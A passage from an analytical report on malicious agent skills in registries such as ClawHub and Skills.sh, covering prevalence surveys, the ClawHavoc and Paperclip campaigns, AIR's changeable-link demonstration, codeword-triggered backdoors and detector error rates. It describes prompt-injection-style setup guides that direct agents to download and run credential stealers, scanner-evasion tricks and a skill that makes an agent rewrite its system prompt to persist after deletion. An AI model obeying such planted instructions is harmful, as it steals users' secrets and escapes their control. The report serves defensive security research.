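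The survey's definition of "vulnerability" covers deliberate malice, insecure code and patterns that could enable harm even if the skill's author intended no harm. A rule-based scanner and a set of language-model filters picked out 12,847 candidates that matched at least one of 14 patterns. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then read each candidate and confirmed or rejected the finding, which left 8,126 skills.

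About half of those skills, 12.8% of the whole sample, had only low-severity problems, such as not specifying a library's version. Another 8.1% had patterns that could be careless or malicious. The remaining 5.2% had high-severity patterns, which the paper describes as likely malicious, such as hidden instructions or code that collects passwords.

The evidence for calling that 5.2% malicious is weak, because a skill's severity rating depends only on which pattern it matches. The researchers read the 87 highest-risk skills themselves and found clear signs of malicious intent in 23, or 0.07% of the sample. This figure is a minimum, because they did not review the other high-severity skills in the same way.

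Two researchers also labelled 200 skills by hand to check the program. They agreed with 52 of the 60 skills it had flagged as vulnerable and found 11 vulnerable skills that it had missed. These results support 26.1% as an estimate of the share of skills that are vulnerable in the paper's broad sense, but not of the share that contain attacks.

Legitimate security-testing skills can look like attacks because they have to search for passwords and sensitive files to test a system's defences. The program flagged 67.4% of the security-testing skills in a smaller, categorised sample. In a manual review of 60 flagged examples, 68.3% behaved like legitimate tools.

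The security company Snyk (2026) scanned 3,984 skills from ClawHub and Skills.sh on 5 February 2026 and found at least one flaw in 36.8% of them. Its categories of flaw include reading outside content, which could contain a prompt injection, and accessing financial accounts, but many legitimate skills are designed to do these things. Snyk reported critical findings, meaning signs of malicious code, deceptive instructions or a suspicious download, in 13.4% of the skills.

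Snyk's staff read the skills and confirmed 76 of them, or 1.9% of the sample, as malicious. The post's headline gives the number of "malicious payloads" as 1,467, but in the text that is the number of skills with any flaw. Snyk sells products that protect against such threats, so it has a commercial interest in the larger number.

The post also warns that a skill installed in the past month has a 13% chance of containing a critical flaw. That would follow only if people installed skills at random. In Snyk's scan, none of the skills in a curated top 100 from Skills.sh had a critical finding, so the risk for someone who installs only well-known skills is probably much lower.

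### Attacks confirmed by running the skills

An overlapping team, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), then looked only for deliberate attacks in *Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild*. They collected 98,380 skills from the same two registries in January 2026. They counted a skill as malicious if it showed at least one of six kinds of harmful behaviour, such as stealing credentials or manipulating the agent, and its design indicated intentional abuse rather than a mistake.

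The researchers first searched every skill for suspicious patterns, which left 4,287 candidates. They ran each candidate in an isolated container stocked with fake passwords and keys, using three to five different requests and a limit of 60 seconds. The container recorded network connections, file access and system commands. For 762 skills, it recorded something suspicious, such as a fake password leaving the machine. Two researchers then independently read the logs and code of those skills and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the collection.

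One actor produced 85 of the 157 skills, or 54.1%. Each of the 85 impersonated a different brand but used the same template, with 26 identical lines. Without that actor, the total would have been 72 skills, or 0.07%. A single publisher can therefore greatly change figures this small by starting or stopping.

This probably helps explain why Snyk's confirmed rate was about 12 times as high. Snyk sampled ClawHub in early February, when attackers were flooding it with malicious skills. It also counted copies under different names or accounts separately, and reports that one account had published more than 40 skills that followed an identical pattern. Snyk did not require a skill to misbehave in a sandbox, so its reviewers could count attacks that a 60-second run would have missed.

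### Disputed labels and duplicate copies

Yang, Ying and colleagues reviewed the 157 confirmed skills again when they built a test set for detectors, and judged intent separately from harm. They labelled a skill malicious if its design showed an intent to compromise the user, and suspicious if they could not determine the intent. If the intent was legitimate, they labelled the skill risky if its behaviour could cause harm and benign if they found no harmful behaviour.

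By this standard, only 95 of the 157 were malicious. The team judged 34 to be benign, and the other 28 were risky or suspicious. The same collection of skills can therefore support very different headline figures:

| What is counted | Skills | Share of collection |
|---|---|---|
| Matched a suspicious pattern | 4,287 | 4.4% |
| Did something suspicious in the sandbox | 762 | 0.77% |
| Malicious, according to Liu, Chen and colleagues | 157 | 0.16% |
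| Malicious, according to Yang, Ying and colleagues | 95 | 0.10% |

Liu, Chen and colleagues cited the registries' removal of 147 of the 157 skills within 30 days as independent support for their labels. The relabelling weakens that argument. Only 10 skills stayed up, so the registries must have removed at least 24 of the 34 that Yang, Ying and colleagues considered benign. A registry may well delete a reported skill as a precaution, without establishing its author's intent. The later team's labels are judgements too, and no survey can check either set of labels against what the skills' authors intended.

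Duplicates affected the benchmark MalSkillBench even more. It includes 703 malicious skills found on public registries. Yang, Ying and colleagues compared the skills' file paths and contents, ignoring the registry's own records, and found only 193 distinct skills, of which they confirmed 148 as malicious.

Even 148 may overstate the number of different attacks, because this method removes only exact copies. It removed none of the 157 skills in the other collection, although 85 of them came from a single template with the brand names changed. A registry has to find all 703, because every copy can harm someone who installs it, but a researcher who wants to know how many kinds of attack exist, or to test a detector fairly, should count each attack once.

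### Checking flagged skills against their repositories

Holzbauer and colleagues tried to separate threats from false alarms by looking at the project around each skill. Most skills outside ClawHub come from GitHub repositories, where the documentation and other code may explain why a skill reads credentials or runs commands.

The researchers sampled 2,887 pairs, each made up of a repository and a skill in it that both Cisco's scanner and GPT-5.3 had rated as a serious risk. A language model read excerpts from the skill, the repository's introductory file and up to three other files. It judged whether the skill fitted the project and whether the project looked malicious.

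Only 15 pairs, or 0.52% of a sample that two scanners had already flagged, remained suspicious. The paper's abstract gives this percentage without its denominator, so a reader could easily take it for the share of all skills that are malicious.

The result suggests that most of the alarms were false, but it does not establish that 99.48% of them were. An attacker who controls the repository as well as the skill can write documentation that makes the skill look normal. The 15 cases also include only skills that matched their repository, in projects that looked suspicious themselves, so an attack slipped into a legitimate project would not be among them. In 121 pairs, the repository offered little support for the skill or was itself small, new or little used, but the researchers did not count these pairs as suspicious on that basis.

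Two researchers manually reviewed 18 repositories and judged all of them benign. With a sample that small, up to about 15% of the flagged repositories could still be malicious, at 95% confidence. The whole analysis excludes ClawHub because its skills have no GitHub repository to compare them with. ClawHub had the highest rate of alarms and was the target of the February campaign, so the 0.52% figure cannot be applied to it.

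### Inherited flaws and flaws specific to agents

Careless mistakes matter because an attacker can exploit them without publishing a skill. For example, a well-intentioned developer might write a travel skill that inserts a city name into a system command without checking it. An attacker could then email the user a command where the city name should be, and the agent might pass it to the skill. In *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) looked for such flaws in all 48,682 skills in a March 2026 copy of ClawHub.

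The census covers only unintentional flaws. To keep deliberate attacks out, the researchers treated a skill as malware if it showed at least two of eight signs, such as disguised code or instructions to keep something secret from the user. They then divided the flaws into those that skills inherit from ordinary software and those that arise because a language model reads the skill's text and output:

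| Flaw | Origin | Flagged by program | Remaining after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library with a known vulnerability | Inherited | 1,555 | 47 where the agent's input can reach the flaw |
| Unsafe handling of input in the skill's own code | Inherited | 848 | 315 |
| Risky installation commands in SKILL.md | Specific to agents | 3,440 | about 910 |
| Passwords or keys printed in output that the agent reads | Specific to agents | 2,511 | 22, and perhaps 125 more |

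The figures of 910 and 125 are estimates from a partial review. The reviewers read all 848 cases of unsafe code and all 433 printed-output cases in which the program had found evidence of a password or key nearby.

In the row on vulnerable libraries, the percentage depends heavily on the denominator. The 1,555 affected skills are 49.6% of the skills whose library versions the researchers could determine, but only 3.2% of the registry, since most skills don't declare any libraries. The 47 skills in which an agent's input could reach the vulnerable function are 0.1% of the registry.

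Most of these vulnerable libraries seem to result from neglect. In 78.3% of the affected skills, at least one flaw was already public when the skill was published. Copying also made the problem worse. Five authors had included automatically generated lists of everything installed on a computer, and those lists account for 85.8% of the vulnerable Python versions that skills specified exactly. Six months later, authors had fixed only 1.7% of the problems that the researchers could recheck.

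Flaws in a skill's own code are rarer but easier to exploit. The researchers reproduced 22 of them in a sandbox and exploited 21. They also tested 200 flagged skills by giving an agent running GPT-4o-mini outside content that contained a harmless test command. The agent ran the command with 48.5% of the skills, but in nearly all of these cases the agent's command line executed it before the skill started. The command reached a flaw in the skill itself in only 5.0% of the sample, so most of the successes resulted from how the agent runs commands and could have happened with a flawless skill. GPT-4o-mini is also a small, older model, and newer ones given such content may be less likely to follow commands in it.

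Ordinary software scanners tend to overlook the risk from installation commands in SKILL.md files. Genuinely risky commands appeared in about 910 SKILL.md files, compared with about 40 separate installation scripts.

### Dormant triggers

Surveys can easily miss backdoors. Liu, Chen and colleagues ran each candidate for at most a minute, so a skill that waited for a certain date or a particular user would have passed. They still found that two of the 157 confirmed skills stayed dormant until they received a codeword, and that another downloaded a second payload only under certain conditions, such as outside working hours. Triggers like those in the laboratory studies therefore exist on public registries, but the survey gives no reliable estimate of how common they are.

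One figure in the paper looks like such an estimate. The researchers reviewed 413 of the 4,130 candidates they had not confirmed as malicious, and report that 93.2% contained dormant triggers that the test had not activated. At that rate, about 3,850 of the unconfirmed candidates would contain dormant triggers, nearly 25 times the number of confirmed attacks. But the paper never defines "dormant trigger", and the term might include any code that runs only under some condition, which is common in ordinary software.

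The same review found that 1.9% of the sample were attacks that unfolded only over several sessions. If that rate held for all the unconfirmed candidates, the survey missed about 80 malicious skills, which would raise the total by half. This estimate excludes the 94,093 skills that matched no suspicious pattern, because the researchers did not run them through the main sandbox test.

None of the other surveys tried to activate hidden triggers across a registry. Liu, Wang and colleagues report that delayed or conditional code was one reason their program missed vulnerable skills in its validation sample.

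### Content that arrives or changes later

Some skills download instructions or code each time they run. Their published files may be harmless when scanned, and a scan cannot establish what an outside server will send later. Snyk found this ability in 2.9% of ClawHub skills and 21% of its confirmed malicious ones. Li, Guo and colleagues confirmed 445 skills whose SKILL.md contained instructions to download a script and run it immediately, though many legitimate programs also install software this way.

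A skill can also change hands. Skills.sh lists skills but downloads them from their creators' GitHub repositories. If a creator renames an account, someone else may be able to register the old name and put new files at the same address. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 skills on Skills.sh and SkillsDirectory that pointed to seven repositories open to this takeover. One of the skills had 2,032 downloads. The researchers reserved the account names to protect users and did not report any exploitation of the weakness. A survey conducted before a takeover would have correctly classified those skills as harmless.

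Liu, Wang and colleagues also could not examine 7,353 of the 42,447 skills they had collected, because the repositories had disappeared. If platforms removed some of these skills for being malicious, the survey underestimates how many attacks users faced.

### Metadata written to win selection

None of these surveys counted skills whose names or descriptions were written mainly to make agents choose them. The closest category is "behaviour manipulation" in the December 2025 survey, which includes instructions that bias an agent's choice of tools. It appeared in 26 of 1,218 skills, but the category also covers other kinds of influence, and the researchers deliberately oversampled rare problems.

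Liu, Chen and colleagues found that 84.2% of the individual vulnerabilities in their confirmed malicious skills were in SKILL.md, not in scripts. They did not separate the header from the body, so this figure does not measure how many attackers used the description. It also covers only skills that did something harmful, so it would likely exclude a metadata-only attack like MetaCascade.

A survey could look for such attacks by comparing copies of skills. MetaCascade republishes an existing skill with new metadata, so the original and the copy should have nearly the same instructions and code but different names and descriptions. Li, Guo and colleagues found 2,538 groups of nearly identical skills on ClawHub, about a fifth of which included copies by different authors. They used these groups to study how vulnerabilities spread and did not compare the descriptions. Comparing them would show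 which copies had been reworded and whether agents preferred those copies, although an honest developer's improved version of someone else's skill would look much the same.

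## Reported attacks and live demonstrations

Reports of individual attacks describe how attackers got people and agents to run malicious skills. ClawHavoc, the first large campaign, used few of the techniques explored in laboratory studies. Its skills had familiar-looking names and instructions to install a helper program, which was malware. In later cases, a skill looked harmless at first, and the harmful part arrived only after it had gathered installs. Researchers have confirmed what the malware does, but the published figures are for skills, downloads and installs, not victims.

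### How ClawHavoc worked

In January 2026, OpenClaw was only a few months old and had already been renamed twice, from Clawdbot to Moltbot to OpenClaw. The first malicious skill, a supposed trading bot for the prediction market Polymarket, appeared on ClawHub on 27 January, according to *ClawHavoc*, a report by the Chinese security company Antiy's emergency response team (Antiy CERT). Several more followed over the next two days. On 31 January, seven accounts published 386 malicious skills, 354 of them from one account. The security company Koi (2026) disclosed the attack on 1 February and named it ClawHavoc.

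The attackers first chose names that people were likely to search for or mistype. Koi found 29 skills with names resembling ClawHub's own, some with a single letter doubled. It also found 111 cryptocurrency tools, 57 YouTube utilities and 17 skills advertised as working with Gmail and other Google services. Many had the same name apart from a random suffix, so one search could return several malicious copies.

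The descriptions looked professional. Antiy found supporting documents of 500 to 700 lines, probably written by AI, that covered what a skill did, how to connect it to outside services and when to use it. A prerequisites section then listed another program that the skill supposedly needed to work.

On Windows, that program came from GitHub in a password-protected archive, which antivirus software cannot look inside. The instructions included the password. Mac users had to copy a command from another website into their terminal, and the command downloaded malware from the attackers' server. Security researchers call this trick ClickFix. The victim runs the malicious command, believing that it repairs or sets up something.

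The Mac malware was Atomic Stealer, which criminals can rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. It copies saved passwords, browser data, keys to remote servers, and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. Antiy found that it first showed a fake prompt for the user's system password. Trend Micro, another security company, analysed a variant that also took files from the user's desktop, documents and downloads folders. The Windows program recorded keystrokes.

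In the main campaign, the skills' names attracted users and the text of SKILL.md delivered the attack. The malware was on outside servers, so the skill's folder did not need to contain any malicious code.

It is less clear whether people or agents followed the instructions. Koi and Antiy mostly describe a person downloading a file or pasting a command, and Antiy stresses that the attack did not rely on OpenClaw to do the downloading. Unit 42 describes some of the same false prerequisites as instructions to the agent. Both accounts can be right, because people and agents read the same file. But this uncertainty means ClawHavoc is not good evidence of how readily agents obey malicious text. Even an agent that refused every such instruction would not have protected a user who entered the command themselves.

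Six of the malicious skills in Koi's first audit worked differently from the rest. Three carried the attack in their own code. Two of these contained a genuine market-search program with one harmful line around line 180, which gave the attacker control of the computer whenever someone ran a search. The third posed as a weather tool and sent out the file where OpenClaw keeps its passwords for other services. The other three skills asked users to install a fake authentication program. Koi lists these three as a separate campaign, although their Mac version fetched its malware from the same server as ClawHavoc.

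### Why the counts of malicious skills differ

Within about two weeks, security researchers had published totals ranging from 341 to 1,184. They counted different things:

| Date in 2026 | Counted by | Malicious skills | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February | Koi | 341 | All 2,857 skills on ClawHub at the time |
| 1–3 February | OpenSourceMalware | 386 | Skills published from 31 January to 2 February |
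| 5 February | Antiy | 1,184 | ClawHub's historical repository, including removed skills |
| 16 February | Koi | 824 | Continued scanning as ClawHub passed 10,700 skills |

Koi researcher Oren Yomtov used an OpenClaw bot for the first audit and validated every finding himself. He attributed 335 of the 341 skills to ClawHavoc.

Paul McCarty reported the figure of 386 on OpenSourceMalware, a site where researchers share findings about malicious software packages. It covers one wave of uploads that all used the same control server. McCarty also found 28 malicious skills from 27 to 29 January, so his total for the week was 414. Antiy also gives 386 for the wave but dates all of it to 31 January.

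Antiy's total of 1,184 is the highest because it includes skills that the registry had already removed. It may also count several versions of the same skill, since a historical repository may hold more than one. The jump from 341 to 1,184 in four days therefore doesn't mean that the campaign more than tripled. Koi's count of 16 February is lower than Antiy's from eleven days earlier, so the two counts can't both be measuring the growth of the same thing. Two accounts published 1,067 of Antiy's 1,184, or 90%.

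The lists also overlap, so adding them up would count many skills twice. An early notice, ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026), reports more than 230 malicious skills across ClawHub and GitHub for 27 January to 1 February. This is probably a partial count of the same wave.

The reported share of malicious skills depends just as much on method. Koi's first count was 11.9% of the registry. Its second was less than 8%, because the number of skills on ClawHub had almost quadrupled while the number of malicious ones had only slightly more than doubled. Unit 42 cites a Bitdefender estimate of about 17% for the registry's first weeks. *ClawdPwned*, an academic audit of 2,556 skills, identified 49 (1.9%) as likely malicious. Some audits may have examined the registry before removals and others after, and they defined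 "malicious" differently.

### Inflated downloads and O'Reilly's demonstration

The most active ClawHavoc account had almost 7,000 downloads in early February, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Hundreds of Malicious Crypto Trading Add-Ons Found in Moltbot/OpenClaw*. Antiy found that 60 skills from another account were still available on 5 February, with a total of 14,285 downloads. These figures show how far the skills spread but not how many people were victims, because security companies and automated programs also download skills, and a person who downloads one may never install the false prerequisite.

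A few days before the main wave, Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security firm Dvuln, showed that a skill's download count could be faked. He published a skill called "What Would Elon Do", advertised as helping people make decisions like Elon Musk. O'Reilly told The Stack that he had raised its count to more than 4,000 by repeatedly sending the same download request. The registry did not limit such requests or check whether they came from one person. The false count put the skill at the top of the download chart, and developers in seven countries downloaded it before he ended the experiment.

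The skill's payload was harmless and, according to 404 Media, showed users a message saying that someone had hacked them "harmlessly". According to a case study on Prompt Risk DB, a site that catalogues attacks on AI systems, when a user activated the skill, Claude Code read a second file containing an instruction to contact O'Reilly's server, which logged the request. The download count led people to choose the skill, but the instruction that triggered the payload was outside the header.

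The figure of seven countries comes from O'Reilly's own report, but there is some outside evidence on the download count. After O'Reilly replaced the skill with a version that did nothing, a third-party listing, SecureClaw's *What would Elon do*, showed 4,501 downloads and 3 installs. ClawHub's install counts omit anyone who has turned reporting off, so more than three people may have installed it. Even so, the download count would have been a large overestimate of the number of users.

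Some later coverage described the demonstration as a real attack. Coinlive reported that the skill was a trojan that stole wallet keys and had caused users losses. It attributed this to a news service, which got it from a monitoring company. The claim conflicts with O'Reilly's account and with the harmless message that 404 Media described, so it should not count as a confirmed case of harm.

O'Reilly soon became OpenClaw's security representative, but a similar flaw remained, and Silverfort used it in its own demonstration. Silverfort reported the flaw on 16 March, and OpenClaw's developers fixed it in under 24 hours, according to VPN Central's *ClawHub flaw let attackers fake download counts and push a malicious skill*.

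### Attacks on ClawHub after the first wave

Attackers continued to use ClawHavoc's method after the campaign ended. On 17 May, an account published two skills for users of TradingView, a service for traders. Both skills used the same kind of false prerequisite, with another website supplying the command. Unit 42, which found them, reports that the attackers had switched to a new server and different malware. In a third skill, omnicogg, the README file started with the command to install the old malware. The attackers had added 22 MB of meaningless characters after it because many scanners skip files that large.

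Unit 42 also found two skills that made money for their publishers without installing malware. The first, money-radar, offered financial advice to people in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. Each time it ran, it instructed the agent to fetch a list of about 60 products from the publisher's server and recommend them through links that earned the publisher a commission. The publisher could change the list at any time, so users could not learn what the skill would recommend later by checking it before installation.

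The second, letssendit, directed agents to pool cryptocurrency in the publisher's wallet for the launch of a new token. The publisher would buy tokens at the lowest price before giving the agents any, then sell to outside buyers who mistook the agents' purchases for real demand. Neither skill needed to break into anything, because the agents following its written instructions already had the authority to give advice or make payments.

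OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them. Unit 42 does not say how many victims there were or how much money was lost.

### Plugins under official publisher names

A careful reader could notice ClawHavoc's misspelt names, but in June 2026 the security company Manifold found imitations that were harder to spot. ClawHub lets plugin publishers put a scope, such as @openclaw, before a package's name to show which organisation it comes from. Manifold found 23 plugins that used the official @openclaw and @clawhub scopes but belonged to unrelated accounts.

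The registry's reservation of those scopes for their owners did not cover every plugin already published, according to Help Net Security's *23 ClawHub plugins squatting official scopes expose AI registry security gaps*. On npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, only verified members of an organisation can publish under its scope. Manifold reported the problem on 17 June. By 19 June, ClawHub had removed all 23 plugins from its listings and set up a way to dispute the use of a name, according to HEAL Security.

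This case concerns plugins, not skills, and only the publisher's name was misleading. Manifold's head of research, Ax Sharma, argues that an official-looking scope is a risk even if the code behind it is not malicious. That is reasonable, because the plugin's owner could add a payload later and people would trust the plugin as the registry's own. But the finding shows only an opportunity for an attack, with no confirmed harm to users.

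### Cloned skills that turned malicious

In a July campaign, an attacker used a lookalike publisher to imitate Paperclip and Browser Use, two popular AI tools, and changed the skills after publishing them. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain*, published in August 2026, reconstructs the campaign from the attacker's public files, archived pages and test runs of the skills.

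On 2 July, the attacker set up a GitHub organisation with a name close to Paperclip's and copied the project's entire source code into it, including its skills. By 5 July, Skills.sh, which the company Vercel runs, was offering the copied skills straight from that repository. The skill files were still identical to the real ones. On 6 July, the attacker hid a malware downloader elsewhere in the repository, but did not change the skills until 11 July.

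The attacker then added a poisoned setup guide in seven places. The main skill files still described ordinary tasks and directed the agent to the guide only if it needed to install or start Paperclip. In the guide, the attacker presented their own copy as the only supported version, warned against the real package, and told the agent to download and run a program from the attacker's server. On a Mac or Linux machine, that program checked 127 locations for passwords, access keys and similar secrets, and sent what it found to the attacker.

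This exploited staged loading, because a reviewer who reads only SKILL.md never sees the harmful command. Some of the skills also sent the agent to another skill in the family, which led to the guide.

The same attacker published two packages with similar malware on PyPI, the main registry for Python code. Other researchers spotted the first in under two hours and the second within an hour. The poisoned skills stayed up for 22 days and appeared on their own registry's trending list. One likely reason is that the Python packages contained the malware, which established scanners are built to detect, while the skills contained only an English-language guide with a download command.

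Vercel and GitHub removed the skills within 12 hours of Zenity's report. By then, Skills.sh displayed more than 1.7 million installs for the family. Zenity warns that this figure does not count users and that it does not know how many victims there were. Individual skills had install counts near 300,000, and six of them appeared on the archived trending list. If people usually installed the family together, the 1.7 million installs would represent around 300,000 installations of the family.

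Even that figure could be far higher than the number of people affected. One skill already had 2,264 installs when it first appeared in the records, three days after the attacker created the repository. That seems like a lot for an unknown copy and may include automated downloads. The total also includes installs from before 11 July, when the skills were still clean. After that date, an agent would open the poisoned guide only if it had to set up Paperclip.

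Parts of Zenity's account have outside support. Amazon's package scanner and an independent researcher, Kamil Mańkowski, had reported the Python packages, and the two platforms took down everything Zenity identified. Zenity's researchers saw the server deliver a working credential stealer, but no named user or company has confirmed a theft in the published accounts.

Zenity presented the campaign at the Black Hat security conference together with wider findings, for which it has published less evidence. One skill told the agent to rewrite its system prompt so that the skill would come back if the user deleted it, according to The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale*. Another replaced Claude's built-in tool for writing skills with a copy. Zenity also found that someone had reserved hundreds of empty package names, which it believes are for future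 attacks. The Next Web notes that Zenity sells security for agents and used the research to promote a tool for testing skills. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* notes that deleting the skills from the registry does not remove them from users' computers, so people who installed them have to remove them themselves.

### AIR's skill and the page behind its link

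In the Paperclip case, anyone who rescanned the skills after 11 July could have found the poisoned guide. On 22 June 2026, the security firm AIR published an account of a demonstration it had built in which a rescan would have found nothing, because the skill itself never changed.

The skill, brand-landingpage, asked users about their brand and offered to build them a web page with Google's design tool Stitch. AIR submitted it to a GitHub repository that held 156 skills and had about 36,000 stars. The maintainers accepted it after a few days, so the skill appeared under a project that many people already trusted. AIR then advertised it on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers, according to The Hacker News (2026).

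The skill instructed the agent to set up Stitch by following the documentation at a web address that looked like Google's but belonged to AIR. At first the address led to the genuine documentation, and every scanner that AIR tried rated the skill as safe. Once enough people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page with one that contained instructions to download and run a script. The script sent the user's email address to AIR and did nothing else.

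The review had therefore covered the skill but not the outside page from which the agent later took its instructions. A registry that blocked changes to published versions of a skill would not have prevented this. Reviewers would also have to keep checking the outside page for as long as anyone used the skill.

In *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, Hoppe (2026) checked what he could of AIR's account. In September he found the skill still in the GitHub repository and read it line by line. It contained no malicious command, and the only thing wrong with it was the address it gave. It told the agent to treat the documentation as the final authority, install whatever was missing and avoid troubling the user with technical details. Hoppe points out that an honest developer might write the same instructions for a new tool.

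AIR says that the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts, and that it could have taken full control of every one. Nobody outside the company has confirmed these claims, and Constantin (2026), in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*, also attributes the number to AIR. AIR counted agents by the addresses that the script sent back, so the total could include some people more than once unless it removed duplicates. AIR was also about to open a marketplace for vetted skills, which it promoted at the end of the report.

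AIR's method is better supported than its number. The Hacker News confirms that the scanners AIR named examine only the files a publisher submits, and reports that others have independently demonstrated the weakness with outside links. The Skills.sh campaign and money-radar also show that real publishers use content they can change later. AIR's experiment did no known damage, but AIR says it collected the email addresses of people who did not know they were taking part.

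### Hidden triggers in public cases

None of these attacks used a hidden trigger like those in SkillTrojan, ElasticBack or BadSkill. ClawHavoc's malware ran as soon as someone followed the setup instructions, and the backdoor in the two Polymarket skills ran on every search.

The Paperclip campaign comes closest to a laboratory backdoor. Zenity found four ways the campaign's malware could start: an agent following the setup guide, a user importing or running one of the Python packages, an automatic step during installation, and ordinary use of the copied Paperclip program. That program ran the malware only once in each folder, which made repeated activity harder to notice. But all four triggers occur during normal setup or use. Unlike a laboratory backdoor, which is supposed to survive testing of this kind, the malware would also have started for a tester who installed and used the software.

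Attackers may not have needed anything as elaborate as a trigger. A publisher who changes a skill or a linked page after the review gets much of the same benefit, because the skill is harmless during testing and does harm later. The publisher also doesn't have to get a trigger to the victim's agent. But the harmful version reaches everyone who uses the skill, so someone is more likely to notice it.

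Public reports may also be misleading, since a backdoor that stayed dormant would be the hardest kind to discover. The two skills that Liu, Chen and colleagues found, designed to activate on a codeword, are evidence that some publishers have tried dormant backdoors. Their survey does not show whether anyone ever sent the codeword to a victim's agent.

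## Tests of the detectors that registries use

Public registries increasingly rely on detectors to find malicious skills. In a test of six detectors, the best ones caught more than 90% of malicious skills but flagged 6% to 18% of benign ones. At these error rates, nearly all flags would be false alarms on a registry where malicious skills are rare.

### Three designs

The simplest detectors use fixed rules to search a skill's files for suspicious patterns, such as code that reads a stored password and then opens a network connection. ClawHub's moderation engine works this way and takes about a twentieth of a second per skill. But this method detects only patterns that someone anticipated, and a harmful request in ordinary English can be worded in countless ways.

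Other detectors combine rules with a language model. Cisco's Skill Scanner gives the model the skill's text in a single prompt and has it list security problems and rate their severity. The model can add to the rules' findings or raise their severity, but it cannot remove any. NVIDIA's SkillSpector has the model examine each file for particular kinds of attack, then review all the findings and discard those it cannot confirm. It then adds up the scores of the remaining findings and advises against installation if the total is too high.

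The most thorough design gives the whole package to an agent, which opens and searches the files itself. Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard has its agent determine the project's purpose, look for malicious behaviour and then recheck its own findings. Skill Vetter is a skill, a written procedure that a coding agent follows to inspect other skills.

ClawHub uses SkillSpector and AI-Infra-Guard alongside its own engine. Another registry, SkillMD, uses Skill Scanner and SkillSpector. No registry uses Skill Vetter. According to Yang, Ying and colleagues, skillsmp.com and skills.rest have no scanner.

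A detector that uses fixed rules treats a skill's name and description mostly as more text to search, so it flags them only if they contain a suspicious pattern. A detector that uses a language model or agent can also treat the description as a statement of purpose and judge the rest of the skill against it. For example, reading the user's messages is normal for an email skill but suspicious for a unit converter.

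### Comparing the description with the contents

*SkillConsist* (2026) proposes a detector for such mismatches and defines three kinds. Suppose the description of a spreadsheet skill says that it totals columns and that files stay on the user's computer. If no script calculates totals, that feature is unimplemented. If a script uploads the file, its behaviour conflicts with the description. If the script also deletes old files, which the description never mentions, that behaviour is undeclared. The definition covers only behaviour that can be triggered by using the skill and that affects the agent or something outside the package.

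A mismatch is weak evidence of an attack, because honest authors also write inaccurate descriptions. Yang and colleagues examined 345 mismatch findings that had contributed to false alarms. In 43%, the mismatch was real but did not show malice, for example because the author had overstated what the skill could do. In another 18%, the skill merely lacked an explicit list of permissions. The remaining 39% were wrong or poorly supported. For instance, Skill Scanner reported undeclared command-line use in a skill whose header allowed it, because the header's entry did not exactly match the tool's name.

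The comparison also cannot catch a metadata-only attack with an accurate description, such as MetaCascade. The error rates below do not measure how well detectors handle malicious text in descriptions, because Yang and colleagues left out the *Skill-Inject* cases that put part of the attack there.

### Error rates on seven datasets

Yang and colleagues assembled 886 malicious and 591 benign skills from seven datasets, two collected from public registries and five built by researchers. (The paper's abstract gives a total of 1,147, but its tables add up to 1,477.) They tested six detectors, and ran the ones that use a language model with Qwen3.6, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.4 in turn. They counted a skill as flagged only if the detector's verdict was serious enough to block it or advise against installing it. AI-Infra-Guard gives a score instead of a verdict, so Yang and colleagues chose the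 cut-off.

Each cell gives the miss rate followed by the false-alarm rate:

| Detector | Rules only | Qwen3.6 | DeepSeek-V4 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's own engine | 92.6% / 0.0% | – | – | – |
| skillscan-security | 14.9% / 50.4% | – | – | – |
| Skill Scanner | 63.9% / 12.0% | 4.9% / 17.8% | 5.9% / 17.6% | 11.9% / 16.6% |
| SkillSpector | 48.0% / 17.3% | 31.3% / 7.0% | 14.2% / 10.3% | 5.8% / 22.2% |
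| AI-Infra-Guard | – | 12.5% / 13.6% | 20.2% / 7.3% | 13.9% / 8.5% |
| Skill Vetter | – | 7.0% / 6.3% | 7.6% / 7.1% | 5.4% / 30.8% |

Yang and colleagues rank the detectors by F1, a score that combines precision P (the share of flags that are correct) with recall R (the share of malicious skills caught):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Skill Vetter with Qwen3.6 had the highest F1 score, 0.943. It missed 7.0% of malicious skills and flagged 6.3% of benign ones. Among the detectors that registries use, Skill Scanner with Qwen3.6 scored highest, at 0.919. It missed fewer malicious skills (4.9%) but flagged nearly three times as many benign ones (17.8%).

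ClawHub's own engine never blocked a benign skill, but it caught only 7.4% of the malicious ones, not counting those it rated merely suspicious.

Adding a language model greatly reduced Skill Scanner's misses, but the most expensive model was not the best. Checking one skill with Skill Vetter cost about $0.51 with GPT-5.4 and $0.0012 with Qwen3.6. Checking the 85,130 ClawHub skills that Yang and colleagues collected would cost about $43,000 with GPT-5.4 or $99 with Qwen3.6, and Qwen3.6 would raise far fewer false alarms.

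Results also varied widely between datasets and between models. Among the 95 skills that Yang and colleagues had confirmed as malicious in the collection by Liu, Chen and colleagues, AI-Infra-Guard missed 27% with Qwen3.6 and 91% with DeepSeek-V4. Verdicts on individual skills also changed between runs. Over three runs with Qwen3.6 on all the skills that Yang and colleagues had kept from that collection, AI-Infra-Guard changed its verdict on 64% of them and SkillSpector on 57%. Overall scores changed much less because opposite changes partly cancelled out. A single clean result from either detector is therefore weak evidence that a skill is safe.

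### Why detectors flag benign skills

Yang and colleagues read up to three findings behind each false alarm and sorted 2,790 findings by cause. The largest group, 36%, concerned access to credentials or local files. Nearly half of these flagged ordinary communication with an online service. For example, one detector blocked clawcall, a skill that makes phone calls for the user, because the skill sent an access key back to the company that had issued it.

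Another 19% concerned code that an attacker might exploit, such as code that runs system commands. In over half of these cases the code used only local inputs, such as the user's own files. Nearly all the rest were misreadings, such as treating an example in the documentation as code that would run.

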